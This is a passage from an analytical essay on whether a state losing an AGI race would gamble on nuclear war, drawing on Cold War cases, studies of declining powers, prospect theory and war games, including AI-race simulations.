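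None of these Americans knew at the time how well armed the Soviet forces in Cuba were, and many American generals favoured an invasion. Kristensen and Norris count 158 nuclear warheads on the island when the American blockade began, nearly 100 of them for short-range weapons that could have struck an invasion force. Norris reports that the Soviet commander had authority to use these weapons if the Americans invaded and he lost contact with Moscow, and that Khrushchev withdrew the authority on 22 October, though historians still disagree about whether the commander ever had it. That night, Khrushchev and some colleagues briefly considered using tactical nuclear weapons if American airborne forces attacked, according to the summary of the *Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol* (1962) in the Wilson Center Digital Archive.

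Kennedy's figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that leaders choose how much risk to run. In the brinkmanship formula, with nuclear war valued at −20 and victory at 1, a government should accept a one-in-three risk only if conceding is worth −6 or less, which is far worse than losing everything in dispute. Neither side faced such a loss over Cuba. Bundy's 1% would be much easier to justify. So either Kennedy's estimate was much too high, or both governments had drifted into far more danger than the island was worth. The writer Michael Dobbs supports the second possibility, arguing that the real danger came from unpredictable events that neither leader could fully control.

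Khrushchev gave several reasons for backing down in the Cuban missile crisis. He told the Czechoslovaks that the situation had been "on the verge of war" and that he had needed to act quickly. Castro had written that an American attack was almost imminent and had urged him to launch a nuclear strike if the Americans invaded. Khrushchev was appalled, and said that a first strike could no longer knock out an opponent, because hidden missiles and submarines would survive to strike back, and that millions of Soviet people would die. Kennedy also promised publicly not to invade Cuba, which gave Khrushchev a concession to point to.

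The stronger side was cautious too. The United States had a lead in strategic weapons that a Soviet general later put at about 17 to 1, yet Kennedy chose a blockade instead of air strikes and traded away the Jupiter missiles. According to the Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn’t Matter* (2026), no American president facing a real prospect of nuclear war has believed that dominance was achievable or safe.

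Soviet survival was not at stake before October 1962, and the Soviet Union was already slowly closing the missile gap. Khrushchev took the risk of putting missiles in Cuba to close the gap faster. His successors accepted the slower pace, and within about ten years the Soviet Union had caught up in intercontinental missiles.

### China's small arsenal and its build-up

China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964 and lived with a much smaller arsenal than its rivals for more than fifty years. American intelligence kept expecting it to build more. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency projected in 1984 that China would have over 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 that it would have more than 460 by 2020. In 2020 the Pentagon estimated China's stockpile in the low 200s, while the United States had several thousand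 warheads.

China was weak in other ways for most of this period, and it sometimes had to make concessions. In 1969, after Chinese and Soviet troops fought over a river island, Soviet officials hinted that they might bomb China's nuclear sites. China agreed to border talks and then sought better relations with the United States, a much less risky response than Khrushchev's deployment of missiles to Cuba in 1962.

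China's arsenal has since tripled. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that it had about 620 warheads in mid-2026, and China has built three large fields of missile silos. The Pentagon expects more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. These numbers are uncertain because China has never published any. Kristensen and colleagues can also reach the Pentagon's total only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. Production seems to have slowed recently, and the Pentagon's reports no longer include an earlier projection of 1,500 warheads by 2035. That would still be less than half of the current American stockpile.

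China's larger force makes retaliation more certain. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a first strike destroyed 90% of the warheads and defences stopped half of the rest. Ten warheads would get through from a force of 200, 31 from a force of 620 and 50 from a force of 1,000. Fewer might get through in practice, because China is thought to store nearly all its warheads apart from their launchers.

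The evidence for China's silos is clearer than its reasons for building them. Semafor, summarising an essay by the scholar Tong Zhao, reports that the main driver of the nuclear build-up was a belief in Beijing that China's apparent weakness was inviting American assertiveness. On this account, China did not think its survival was in immediate danger, but it no longer trusted a small arsenal to make the United States careful. The build-up also began when China was growing richer and stronger, so it shows how a rising state responded to one remaining weakness. A declining state might find the same programme harder to pay for.

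### Pakistan's answer to a larger neighbour

Pakistan comes closest to thinking its existence is in question. In 1971 it lost a war with India, and as a result lost East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, where more than half of its people lived. Its leaders started a nuclear weapons programme within weeks. India's economy is now about ten times as large as Pakistan's, and the gap has widened over decades.

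Pakistan has turned to nuclear weapons to make up for this. It refuses to rule out using them first, and Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* that it has about 170. It has also built small ones for the battlefield. Its planners believed that India had a strategy, known as "cold start", for sending eight or nine brigades across the border within two to four days, too quickly and on too small a scale to justify nuclear retaliation against cities. Pakistan responded with Nasr, a short-range missile that could strike such a force on Pakistani soil. Khalid Kidwai, who ran the nuclear programme for many years, said in 2015 that such weapons had "blocked the avenues for serious military operations". Kazmi, a Pakistani brigadier, makes the same claim about Nasr in *Denying Space for War in South Asia* (2026).

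India has not sent those brigades, though nobody can show that Nasr is the reason. It has used its strength in other ways. In 2019 Indian aircraft bombed a site near the Pakistani town of Balakot after a suicide attack in Kashmir. In May 2025, after another terrorist attack, India fired missiles at several Pakistani military facilities. The strikes also damaged the Sargodha complex, whose air base was earlier thought to have a nuclear role.

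Pakistan's response was far milder than its nuclear posture suggests. It fought back for a few days with conventional weapons. The prime minister reportedly called a meeting of the body that controls the nuclear arsenal, but the defence minister played it down and then denied it had happened. Christopher Clary, quoted by Kristensen and colleagues, found less open nuclear signalling than in many earlier crises with India. Dawn's *27 years after Chagai* (2025) concludes that the arsenal has deterred full-scale war but not limited strikes.

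These strikes also followed militant attacks that India blames on Pakistan, so Pakistan is not simply a victim of salami tactics. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) describes a Pakistani campaign of terrorism under the protection of its nuclear weapons, but still judges deterrence between the two countries to be fairly stable. Both states used the nuclear stalemate, with Pakistan, the weaker one, starting small fights and India responding to them.

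A state far behind in AGI may not show the restraint that Pakistan did in 2025. Pakistan could still shoot back with modern aircraft and missiles, which gave its leaders a way to respond without nuclear weapons. A state whose conventional forces failed in the first hours of a war would have fewer such options.

### Russia and American missile defence

Russia's concern has been its ability to retaliate. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was falling behind in electronics, and its leaders feared that new American missiles in West Germany could kill them within minutes. They built Perimeter, a version of the "dead hand" that would let a few duty officers launch the missile force if an attack wiped out the leadership. In November 1983 the NATO exercise Able Archer alarmed some Soviet officials. Robert Gates, later the American defence secretary, considered it potentially one of the most dangerous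 episodes of the Cold War, though historians dispute how close it came to nuclear war. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its leaders used none of their tens of thousands of nuclear weapons to prevent it.

Russia inherited most of that arsenal but had a much smaller economy. In 2002 the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited missile defences since 1972, and then began placing interceptors in Alaska and California, where there are now 44. If each incoming warhead took four interceptors, they could stop eleven warheads, while Russia had well over a thousand on missiles that could reach the United States. Russian leaders worried about what the Americans might build later.

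Their full answer came sixteen years later, in March 2018, when President Vladimir Putin presented several new weapons and said they were a response to the American withdrawal. Avangard is a glider that manoeuvres on its way to the target, and Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile meant to fly around defences. Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to cross an ocean and explode off an enemy coast, out of reach of missile interceptors. Putin announced tests of both Burevestnik and Poseidon in October 2025.

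Russia took these steps against a defence that could stop at most a small fraction of its missiles. A state would probably go further and faster if it feared that AGI would make its arsenal useless. The new weapons protect Russia from attack, but they do not narrow its economic and conventional military gap with the United States.

### What the cases have in common

Nuclear-armed states that fell behind usually found a course between permanent subordination and military action, the two options that AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) presents for a rival. None of them attacked the state that was overtaking them to stop its growth. Nuclear weapons are cheap compared with a modern army or a great economy, so a state that was falling behind in other ways could use its limited money to keep its deterrent credible.

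The nuclear-armed states that fell behind in the past also had time to respond. The United States in 1949 expected about five years of safety, the Soviet Union in 1962 needed about ten years to catch up, and the other shifts lasted for decades. Khrushchev, who made the most dangerous decision, was impatient with a gap that his own engineers were closing. A state behind in AGI might have only a year or two, and its engineers might be falling further behind each month. The slow remedies would then be much less attractive than they were to Khrushchev's successors.

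States' nuclear threats varied with how strongly they felt their survival was threatened. Pakistan, which had already lost half its population when Bangladesh seceded, threatens to use nuclear weapons earliest in a conflict. But it did not use them when Indian missiles hit its bases, and no government in these cases faced the loss of its territory, regime or deterrent within a few months. The cases therefore provide little evidence about how severe a threat to a state's survival must be before it uses nuclear weapons. They show only that the threat must be more severe than an air raid on a military base, the loss of a nuclear monopoly or a humiliating retreat from Cuba.

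Five countries are too few to support a general rule, and their cases are not independent, because each government watched what happened to the others. Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, warns that good historians pay attention to context and to what cannot be generalised, which frustrates people who want policy lessons. Luck may also have affected the outcomes. If Kennedy's estimate of the odds was right, the same decisions in October 1962 would have led to war between a third and half of the time.

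## Statistical studies of decline and of nuclear crises

Political scientists have also counted cases of decline over periods much longer than the nuclear age, and their estimates of how often war followed depend heavily on which states they call declining. By one count, war followed fewer than a quarter of great-power declines since 1870, while by another it followed three-quarters of the contests between a rising and a ruling power over the past 500 years.

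### Great powers that lost their rank

In *Graceful Decline?*, MacDonald and Parent (2011) tested the belief that a great power in decline has few options short of preventive war. They found eighteen cases since 1870 of "acute relative decline", which they defined as losing a place in the ranking of great powers by share of economic output and not regaining it for at least five years.

Most of these states retrenched, meaning they cut their foreign commitments, relied more on allies and held down military spending. MacDonald and Parent count eleven to fifteen of the eighteen (61–83%) in *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, the Belfer Center's summary of the study. War broke out around the time a state lost rank in one to four cases (6–22%). The table gives their averages over five-year periods.

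| | Declining powers | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Change in military personnel | −0.8% | +2.1% (powers not in decline) |
| Change in military spending | +2.2% | +8.4% (powers not in decline) |
| New alliance agreements | 3.6 (large declines only) | 1.75 (all great powers) |

On average, declining powers raised their military budgets, but more slowly than other powers did. They were also 26% less likely than the average great power to start a dispute with another state.

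The finding most relevant to an AGI race is that the faster a state declined, the more it retrenched and avoided disputes. In Levy's theory, faster decline strengthens the motive for preventive war. Both can be true, because a state that declines quickly also loses the money and the chance of winning that would make war attractive. But none of the eighteen states declined as fast as a state might fall behind an AGI leader, so the pattern may not hold at that speed.

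MacDonald and Parent also argue that retrenchment works. Six of the fifteen states that retrenched regained their rank, compared with none of the three that did not. But if each of those three had had the same 40% chance of recovering, all three would still have failed about one time in five.

The sample has other weaknesses. It had shrunk to sixteen cases by the time MacDonald and Parent published their 2018 book on the subject, and Defense One (2018) objects that Britain is the declining power in six of them, more than a third. Germany is the only state in the sample that became more aggressive.

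The historian Philip Zelikow (2019), in *Decline or Renewal?*, objects to measuring decline by GDP alone. This leaves out Germany before 1914, whose leaders were deeply worried about Russia's growth, and China under Mao. During the famine and industrial failure of 1958–1962, China broke with the Soviet Union and attacked India. After the turmoil of the Cultural Revolution, it retrenched and sought better relations with the United States. Zelikow would rather collect the periods in which a government believed it was declining and argued about what to do. He thinks such a list might be three times as long and would still support MacDonald and Parent's main argument.

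Counting beliefs about decline, rather than losses of rank, would also suit the AGI case better. If a second-ranked state's economy fell from 90% to 20% of the leader's, the state would keep its rank unless a third country passed it, and MacDonald and Parent's sample includes only states that lose rank.

### Allison's sixteen rivalries

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, draws on Thucydides, who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on Sparta's fear of Athens's rise. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists sixteen rivalries in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and twelve of them ended in war.

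The tally counts wars begun by the declining side together with wars begun by the rising side. In the 1520s Francis I of France, the ruling power, tried to reverse the Habsburgs' rise by pushing allies to invade their lands. In 1630 Sweden, the rising power, attacked the Habsburg emperor in Germany. Of the two, only Francis was in a position at all like that of a state losing an AGI race.

The two rivalries on the list that fall after 1945, the Cold War and the rivalry of Britain and France with reunified Germany, both stayed peaceful. Twelve of the fourteen earlier rivalries ended in war. Nuclear weapons may explain the difference, but two cases are too few to establish this, and Germany had no nuclear weapons.

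Steve Chan objects to how Allison chose his cases. In a 2019 commentary for the Singaporean institute RSIS, he notes that Allison omits the many wars in which dominant states attacked weak or declining ones, such as the Spanish-American War. Without them, nobody can tell whether war is more likely when a challenger is nearly equal than when the gap in strength is large. Chan adds that with so few cases, a small number of additions could change the result. Adding eight peaceful rivalries would lower the rate of war from 75% to 50%.

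A related problem is that most of the sixteen cases were much smaller than the rivalry between the United States and China, according to *Thucydides’ Trap or Alliance Trap?*, which treats only the two world wars and the Cold War as comparable. Chan also worries that the theory could become self-fulfilling, according to the introduction to *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020). A government that expects war with a rival may treat each dispute as the start of one.

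### Powers whose rise has stalled

In *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, Beckley studies great powers that were catching up and then slowed down. Their economies grew by at least 3.5% a year for a decade, then at no more than half their earlier rate for the next decade. He found nearly a dozen cases in the past 150 years, and none "quietly accepted a new normal of slower growth".

The slowing powers responded in very different ways. After the depressions of the late nineteenth century, the United States raised tariffs, built a large navy and fought Spain. Tsarist Russia occupied parts of Korea and Manchuria. Japan and Germany went to war for resources between the world wars. But when Japan slowed down again in the 1970s, it bought foreign companies, acquired modern ships and aircraft, and patrolled sea lanes up to 1,000 miles from its coast. Beckley counts all of this as expansion, a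 definition so broad that a great power could hardly fail to meet it.

In Beckley's study, all the state-dominated economies that faced closing foreign markets used military coercion or conquest: imperial Russia, imperial Japan, Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and today's Russia. When markets stayed open, as they did for Japan in the 1970s, a stalled power could look for growth through trade and investment. He considers China a high-risk case because its economy is state-led and its access to foreign markets and technology is shrinking. He supports controls on selling it advanced chips but advises against a full technological embargo.

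The nuclear-armed states among Beckley's cases used force against much weaker countries. France intervened a dozen times in its former African colonies after its post-war boom ended in the 1970s, and Russia seized Crimea. None attacked another nuclear power, and the study has no example of a stalled power attacking its main rival's homeland under nuclear deterrence. This pattern fits Posen's account of Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

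Responsible Statecraft's *What if China is not rising, making it more dangerous?* (2022), a review of Beckley's book with Hal Brands, objects that the book treats one of many explanations of the wars of 1914 and 1941 as settled. Several of the other explanations have little to do with fear of decline. Growing powers also expand, so it is unclear whether slowing growth causes expansion. Beckley answers that some of the states he studied changed course when their growth slowed. Russia, for example, had extended its influence in East Asia through trade and investment before it sent troops.

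Beckley's conclusions seem to contradict MacDonald and Parent's because he studies an earlier stage of decline. In *The Dangers of Peak China*, Beckley (2023) argues that declining powers must often retrench to stay solvent, while "peaking" powers still have the means to act and believe their time is short. China, whose growth fell by more than half during the 2010s, already meets his definition. A state that started losing an AGI race would still have most of its strength and would resemble the powers that retrenched only later. The brinkmanship models also suggested that a government has more to gain by resisting early.

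Beckley has since become less definite about where this leads, telling Tufts Now (2026) that the end of rising powers could make rivalry calmer or more dangerous.

### Expected weakness and the start of wars

Counts of declining powers cannot test the preventive motive directly, because the motive depends on what leaders expect, and most data record how strong states were at the time. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, used a statistical model's forecasts of each state's future power in place of leaders' expectations. They found that as a state's expected chance of winning a future war rose, the other state in the pair became more likely to start a war against it.

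Fearon's and Powell's models predict this pattern. Because war between any two states is rare, the pattern is also consistent with MacDonald and Parent's finding that most declining powers stay at peace. If two states had a one-in-a-thousand chance of war each year, an expected shift in power that tripled that chance would still leave a 99.7% chance of peace in any one year.

The test is weakest for pairs of states that can destroy each other, the case most relevant to the AGI question. A forecast of who would win a war means little for such pairs, and nearly all the pairs in the historical record lacked that ability. The forecasts were also made by a researcher, and leaders may have expected different outcomes.

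### Does the larger arsenal win?

A state that falls behind in AGI may also have fewer nuclear weapons than the leader, as China does. Matthew Kroenig has long disagreed with Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann about whether a smaller arsenal matters in a crisis. Their statistical studies, published in the same journal issue in January 2013, reached opposite conclusions.

In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) draws on brinkmanship theory to argue that nuclear war would be terrible for both states but somewhat less so for the one with more weapons, which should therefore be willing to run a slightly higher risk. His data cover 52 "crisis dyads", each consisting of one nuclear-armed state facing another in a crisis. In a later chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, he reports that the superior state was over ten times more likely than the inferior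 one to achieve its basic goals.

Sechser and Fuhrmann collected about 210 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. A compellent threat demands that the other side change what it is doing, for example by withdrawing troops, while a deterrent threat only tells it not to act. Compellent threats by nuclear-armed states worked about 20% of the time, compared with about 32% for states without nuclear weapons. Sechser and Fuhrmann also found no sign that having more warheads than the target helped.

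The studies' findings differ partly because they count different things. Kroenig counts crises, whether or not anybody made a nuclear threat, and compares larger arsenals with smaller ones. Sechser and Fuhrmann count explicit demands, most of which did not involve two nuclear powers, and also compare states that have nuclear weapons with states that do not. Kroenig's data can therefore include a crisis in which the stronger side got what it wanted without making a demand, while Sechser and Fuhrmann's data would leave it out.

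Researchers must also decide who won each crisis. One could reasonably score the Cuban missile crisis as an American victory, and another as a trade, since Kennedy gave up the missiles in Turkey. In a set this small, a few such decisions matter. In a Stimson Center review of Kroenig's 2018 book, the reviewer argues that any conclusion about the nuclear balance depends on a few key cases in which leaders took real risks, and that crises over the Congo and Angola are not among them.

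Kroenig's 52 entries also contain at most 26 separate results, because each confrontation appears twice, once from each side, and when one side wins the other usually loses. The United States was the superior side for much of the period, and it also had the larger economy and the stronger navy, so it is hard to separate the effect of its warheads from that of its other advantages. An AGI race would have the same problem, since the leader would be ahead in nearly everything.

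Critics of Kroenig's theory doubt that the difference in damage is large enough to matter. In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, Charles Glaser argues that Kroenig does not overturn the older view that superiority counts for little once each side can destroy the other. NDU Press (2018) published a review questioning whether American leaders in a crisis would see a meaningful difference between 50 million and 70 million American dead. The brinkmanship formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. If 70 million deaths are worth −20 and 50 million proportionally less, the highest risk a government would run to avoid losing everything in dispute is 4.8% when it faces 70 million deaths and 6.5% when it faces 50 million. That difference is real, but uncertainty about how much each side cares would usually be larger.

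Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev re-examined the two 2013 studies and argue that an arsenal's ability to survive an attack matters, not its relative size. If they are right, a laggard with a few hundred survivable warheads has little to fear from a leader with several thousand, unless the leader gets much better at tracking submarines.

Whichever side of the dispute is right, a state falling behind has little reason to expect brinkmanship to work. If Kroenig is right, the state with the smaller arsenal usually loses. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are rarely effective at making a rival give something up, which is what a demand to halt an AGI programme would require. Governments have nevertheless made many threats that failed, presumably because they expected them to work.

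### Leaders who expect punishment

Powell's model of factions showed why a government might choose a war that is bad for its country. In *War and Punishment* (2000), the political scientist Hein Goemans examined what happens to leaders who lose wars and how the fate they expect affects their willingness to stop fighting.

The leader of a democracy who accepts a modest defeat will probably lose office but can go home safely. A harsh dictator can often survive a modest defeat by suppressing the opposition. Goemans found that leaders of regimes in between, which shut most people out of power but cannot repress them completely, tend to face exile, prison or death whether a defeat is modest or disastrous. They therefore gain little by settling on slightly bad terms. They have reason to do what political scientists call gambling for resurrection, which is to keep fighting for a victory that would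 save them, even if it is unlikely and the attempt makes a disaster more probable.

Goemans's main example is Germany in the First World War. As its prospects worsened, its leaders raised their war aims because they thought only large gains would satisfy the public and prevent a revolution. In early 1917 they began unrestricted submarine warfare, which helped to bring the United States into the war. In Goemans's data, which begin in 1816, wars tended to last longer when the losing side had this in-between type of regime.

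Goemans and Giacomo Chiozza later extended the argument to the start of conflicts. In a 2003 article they found that leaders at greater risk of losing office were less likely to start a crisis. In *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011) they distinguished between ways of losing office. Leaders who feared removal by force, and what would happen to them afterwards, were more likely to start conflicts, while those who expected to leave by ordinary means, such as an election, were not.

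Suppose a leader values victory at 1, nuclear war at −20 and being killed by domestic enemies at −10. If conceding means a safe retirement, valued at 0, the critical risk is 4.8%. If conceding brings an even chance of being killed, it is 29%. The country's losses are the same in both cases, so a rival that considered only those losses would badly misjudge the danger.

Goemans's work also suggests that China's government, which is strongly repressive, could survive a modest loss such as a disputed island. But if a long decline left the state unable to pay its security forces or satisfy its elite, its leaders might move into the in-between group, where concessions are personally dangerous. Offering those leaders safety could then do more to keep the peace than offering trade.

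This evidence warrants caution because most of it concerns leaders who were already at war, and in most of those wars nobody could have destroyed the loser's country in an hour. All-out nuclear war also could not save a leader, though a nuclear crisis could if the other side backed down.

### Too few cases, and the crises that never happened

The nuclear cases alone are too few for any statistical method to show much. None of the five nuclear-armed countries that fell behind, or expected to, started a nuclear war. But if each had had a 13% chance of starting one, there would still have been about an even chance that none did. Even if each had had a 45% chance, there would have been a 5% chance that none did.

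The speed of decline is a further problem. Before the First World War, the American economy grew by about 4% a year and the British by about 2%. At those rates, the ratio between two economies doubles in about 35 years. In the earlier AGI scenario, the ratio doubles in less than five. Russia in the 1990s is probably the nearest precedent, since its economy shrank by more than half relative to the American one in eight years. Russia retrenched, but it had also just given up the ideology and the empire that the rivalry was about.

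Governments also choose which crises to enter, and this distorts counts of crises. Suppose a nuclear-armed state gets its way without explicit threats in 60 of 100 disputes, makes explicit threats in the other 40, and succeeds in 8 of those. A study that counted only the threats would find a success rate of 20%, though the state prevailed in 68 disputes. Similarly, if weak states enter only the crises they care about most, the record will make them look more resolute than they usually are and will omit the concessions they made without a crisis.

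The stronger side's caution also distorts the record. If stronger states in the past avoided pressing nuclear-armed rivals on anything close to their survival, the low number of nuclear gambles partly reflects that restraint. An AGI leader that trusted its advantage and pressed harder would create a kind of crisis that the existing data do not contain.

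## Experiments and war games

Experiments and war games can simulate crises that have never happened, including a race for AGI. Researchers can also change one feature of a crisis and keep the rest the same, which historians cannot do. But no participant's choices could lead to a real nuclear attack, and very few participants had ever run a government.

### Gambling to avoid a sure loss

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked students and university staff to choose between a certain loss of 3,000 Israeli pounds, about a month's income for a typical family, and an 80% chance of losing 4,000. The average loss from the gamble was larger (3,200), yet 92% chose it. When the same sums were gains, 80% took the certain 3,000.

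Their explanation, prospect theory, holds that people judge outcomes against a reference point, usually what they have or expect to have, and take more risk to avoid falling below it than to rise above it. Makino uses this idea to explain Japan's choice in 1941, and it might seem to imply that a state losing an AGI race would behave the same way.

The theory's prediction is less simple than that. People also give small probabilities more weight than they deserve, which is why they buy insurance, and give large probabilities too little. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated the size of both distortions. Applying their estimates to the earlier brinkmanship example, with victory as the reference point, changes the highest risk of nuclear war that a government would run:

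| What conceding costs | Brinkmanship formula | With prospect theory |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in dispute | 4.8% | about 2.3% |
| Everything, plus harm half as bad as nuclear war | 52% | about 67% |

Prospect theory would make a state that is falling behind more cautious than the formula predicts while its losses were tolerable, and more reckless once conceding looked almost as bad as war. Its risk-taking would therefore jump more sharply at the existential threshold. The estimates came from 25 graduate students' choices about modest sums, so they are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

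People also gamble more after a disappointment when the stakes are large. Thierry Post and colleagues (2008) studied 151 contestants on the television show *Deal or No Deal*, whose Dutch version had a top prize of €5 million. Contestants whose expected winnings had just collapsed turned down offers that others would have accepted. So did contestants who had done unusually well, which suggests that losing isn't the only thing that leads people to take risks.

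Politicians behave much like everyone else in these tests. Jona Linde and Barbara Vis (2017) gave choice problems to Dutch members of parliament, who departed from strict calculation in the direction prospect theory predicts, though somewhat less than other people did. Lior Sheffer and colleagues (2018) tested elected politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and found that the wording of a choice strongly affected how much risk they took. The politicians were also more likely than other citizens to keep investing in a failing project because they had already spent money on it. During a long decline, that habit may matter more than a willingness to gamble.

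### Which losses a government counts

In a 2005 review of prospect theory in political science, Jonathan Mercer pointed out how hard it is to tell whether a leader sees himself as losing. Scholars have inferred this from the status quo, leaders' ambitions, the historical analogies they use and even their emotions. A scholar who already knows that a leader gambled will be tempted to find a loss that explains the gamble.

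An AGI race makes this problem acute. At the growth rates in the opening scenario, the laggard would be a third richer after ten years, but its economy would be only about a fifth as large as the leader's. Prospect theory predicts caution if the government compares its position with its own past, since it has gained, and gambling if it compares itself with its rival, since it has lost badly. The theory doesn't predict which comparison the government will make.

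Levy raised other doubts in the 1990s. Laboratory subjects choose alone and know the odds, but governments argue in groups without knowing them, and a group may not share its members' biases. He also noted that a losing state often has an ordinary reason to gamble, since losing may really be terrible. To attribute the gamble to prospect theory, one would have to show that the leader would have refused the same gamble if it had been described as a gain.

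Levy did draw one useful prediction from the theory. People adjust quickly to gains and slowly to losses. If the leader took an island, its government would soon regard the island as its own, while the laggard would still regard it as stolen. Each would then accept extra risk to defend what it saw as its own. This is a problem for salami tactics, which assume that the victim gets used to each small loss.

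### Bargaining for money while power shifts

Economists and political scientists have also built the commitment problem into games played for money. In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Dustin Tingley had volunteers divide a resource over repeated rounds in which their bargaining strength changed. As his model predicted, they wasted more of the resource when further rounds were likely, whereas in most games people cooperate more if they expect to meet again.

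A simplified version shows why. Suppose two players share $10 a round. If they fight, the winner gets $8 in every round from then on and the other $2 is lost. The first player has a 70% chance of winning today but only 30% from tomorrow. Suppose the second player offers everything today and, once stronger, only what the first could expect to get by fighting then.

| Chance of another round | First player's expected total from fighting now | From peace |
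|---|---|---|
| 50% | $11.20 | $12.40 |
| 75% | $22.40 | $17.20 |

Today's generous offer is worth taking if the game will probably end soon, but if it will probably go on, the poor terms that follow outweigh the offer. Michael McBride and Stergios Skaperdas (2014) likewise found that, in a game where fighting could bring a lasting advantage, subjects fought more often as the future became more important.

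These games are good evidence that ordinary people can see a commitment problem and act on it without being angry, confused or ideological. But the subjects knew exactly how and when power would shift, while a state falling behind would have to guess. The loser of a fight also could not retaliate. The games therefore resemble conflict before nuclear weapons, and the earlier calculations suggest that most players would stop fighting if the loser could retaliate.

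### What the public says about using nuclear weapons

In 2015, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked several hundred Americans to imagine a stalled American invasion of Iran. Respondents could continue the ground war, in which 20,000 American soldiers would die, or force a surrender by dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city, killing 100,000 civilians. About 56% preferred the bomb, as did 48% when it would kill two million.

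*Atomic Aversion* (2013), an earlier experiment with Daryl Press, concerned a strike on a terrorist laboratory. About a fifth of respondents preferred a nuclear weapon when a conventional one would work equally well, and about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed.

But Iran and the terrorists in these scenarios could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, so respondents weighed their own soldiers' lives against foreigners' lives. A laggard would also have to consider the risk to its own cities. Alida Haworth, Sagan and Valentino (2019) came closer to that situation by asking 3,000 Americans about a preventive strike on North Korea, which has nuclear weapons. Only about a third favoured a strike, although the United States would have been by far the stronger side.

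Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco (2023) surveyed Russians about a scenario of war with NATO and found strong aversion to nuclear use. Russia is weaker than its main rival in nearly everything except nuclear weapons, so its citizens' answers probably come closest to the position of a state falling behind an AGI leader. But these are survey answers, and the Russian public would have no say in a decision to use nuclear weapons.

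### Officials at the game table

Officials seem more reluctant than the American public to use nuclear weapons. Reid Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) examines declassified records of political-military games that American policymakers and officers played between 1958 and 1972. The players were usually unwilling to use nuclear weapons, even when their side was doing badly. These games had no real consequences either, but the players would have had to defend their choices to colleagues afterwards.

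*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, 2023) tested something close to a laggard's worst fear, losing its deterrent. In a war game, 580 players handled a crisis in which some teams learned that their own nuclear command system was vulnerable to a cyberattack, and some learned that they could attack the enemy's. Teams that could attack usually launched the cyberattack. The vulnerable teams mostly did not respond by striking first, though some loosened human control over launch by delegating authority or turning to automation. Goldstein and Salib predict much the same from a government that doubts its arsenal. In the game, the danger came more from the side with the advantage than from the vulnerable side.

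### Playing out an AI race

The Intelligence Rising games come closest to the AGI question. Players divide into four teams, usually the American and Chinese governments and a technology company from each country, and race to develop the most advanced forms of AI in the game, including AGI. Each turn covers two years. Teams take two policy actions per turn, some in secret, and a facilitator decides the outcomes, often by rolling dice.

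*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three facilitators saw in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. In "quite a few games", the side in second place, sometimes the United States and sometimes China, attacked to stop the leader from reaching the final level. The attacks ranged from cyber operations, which aimed to halt the leader's research or steal its results, to conventional military action. In a few games, players used nuclear weapons.

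Military power seldom mattered much before the last turns of the games, except over Taiwan. In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded the island, largely to seize its chip factories. Taiwan's fall slowed the Western companies but did not decide the race.

The facilitators think the runner-up attacked because it saw the leader's success as a threat to its existence. They came to regard an agreement guaranteeing the losing state's autonomy as critical to a good outcome. But when teams signed a deal to slow down or develop the technology together, the facilitator secretly asked each one whether it would comply, and usually at least one cheated.

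This supports Fearon's account of the commitment problem, but there are several reasons to discount it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't count the attacks, and facilitators filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games. The same three people designed the game, judged the players' moves and interpreted them, as they acknowledge. Most of the players were specialists or trainees in AI or its governance, and many had probably heard beforehand that a race would end in conflict. Most were also from Britain and the United States, so the "Chinese" decisions were Western guesses about China.

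The game also ends around the time someone deploys the most advanced AI, so a team that attacks in the final turn does not have to live through the retaliation. Several teams often reached the final level at the same time, so a runner-up was generally close behind. The games therefore provide some evidence about a government that still hopes to win and sees its last chance disappearing, but very little about one that has been losing for ten years.

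A RAND exercise called Two Moonshots gives a calmer picture, although its players, acting as American officials, faced only the prospect of falling behind. In the scenario, as Girven summarises it, China announces a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months, while an American company says it has already built AGI and wants Washington's help. The exercise ran six times. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants argued over whether the technical claims were true, and often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation to speed up American development. The players had a plausible way to stay ahead, which a state already behind might not have. Their uncertainty over the claims also suggests that a government might not know whether it was ahead or behind.

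### Language models facing a deadline

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) replaced the human players with language models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit. In the other twelve, the side holding more territory after 12 to 20 turns won, unless one side had already won outright.

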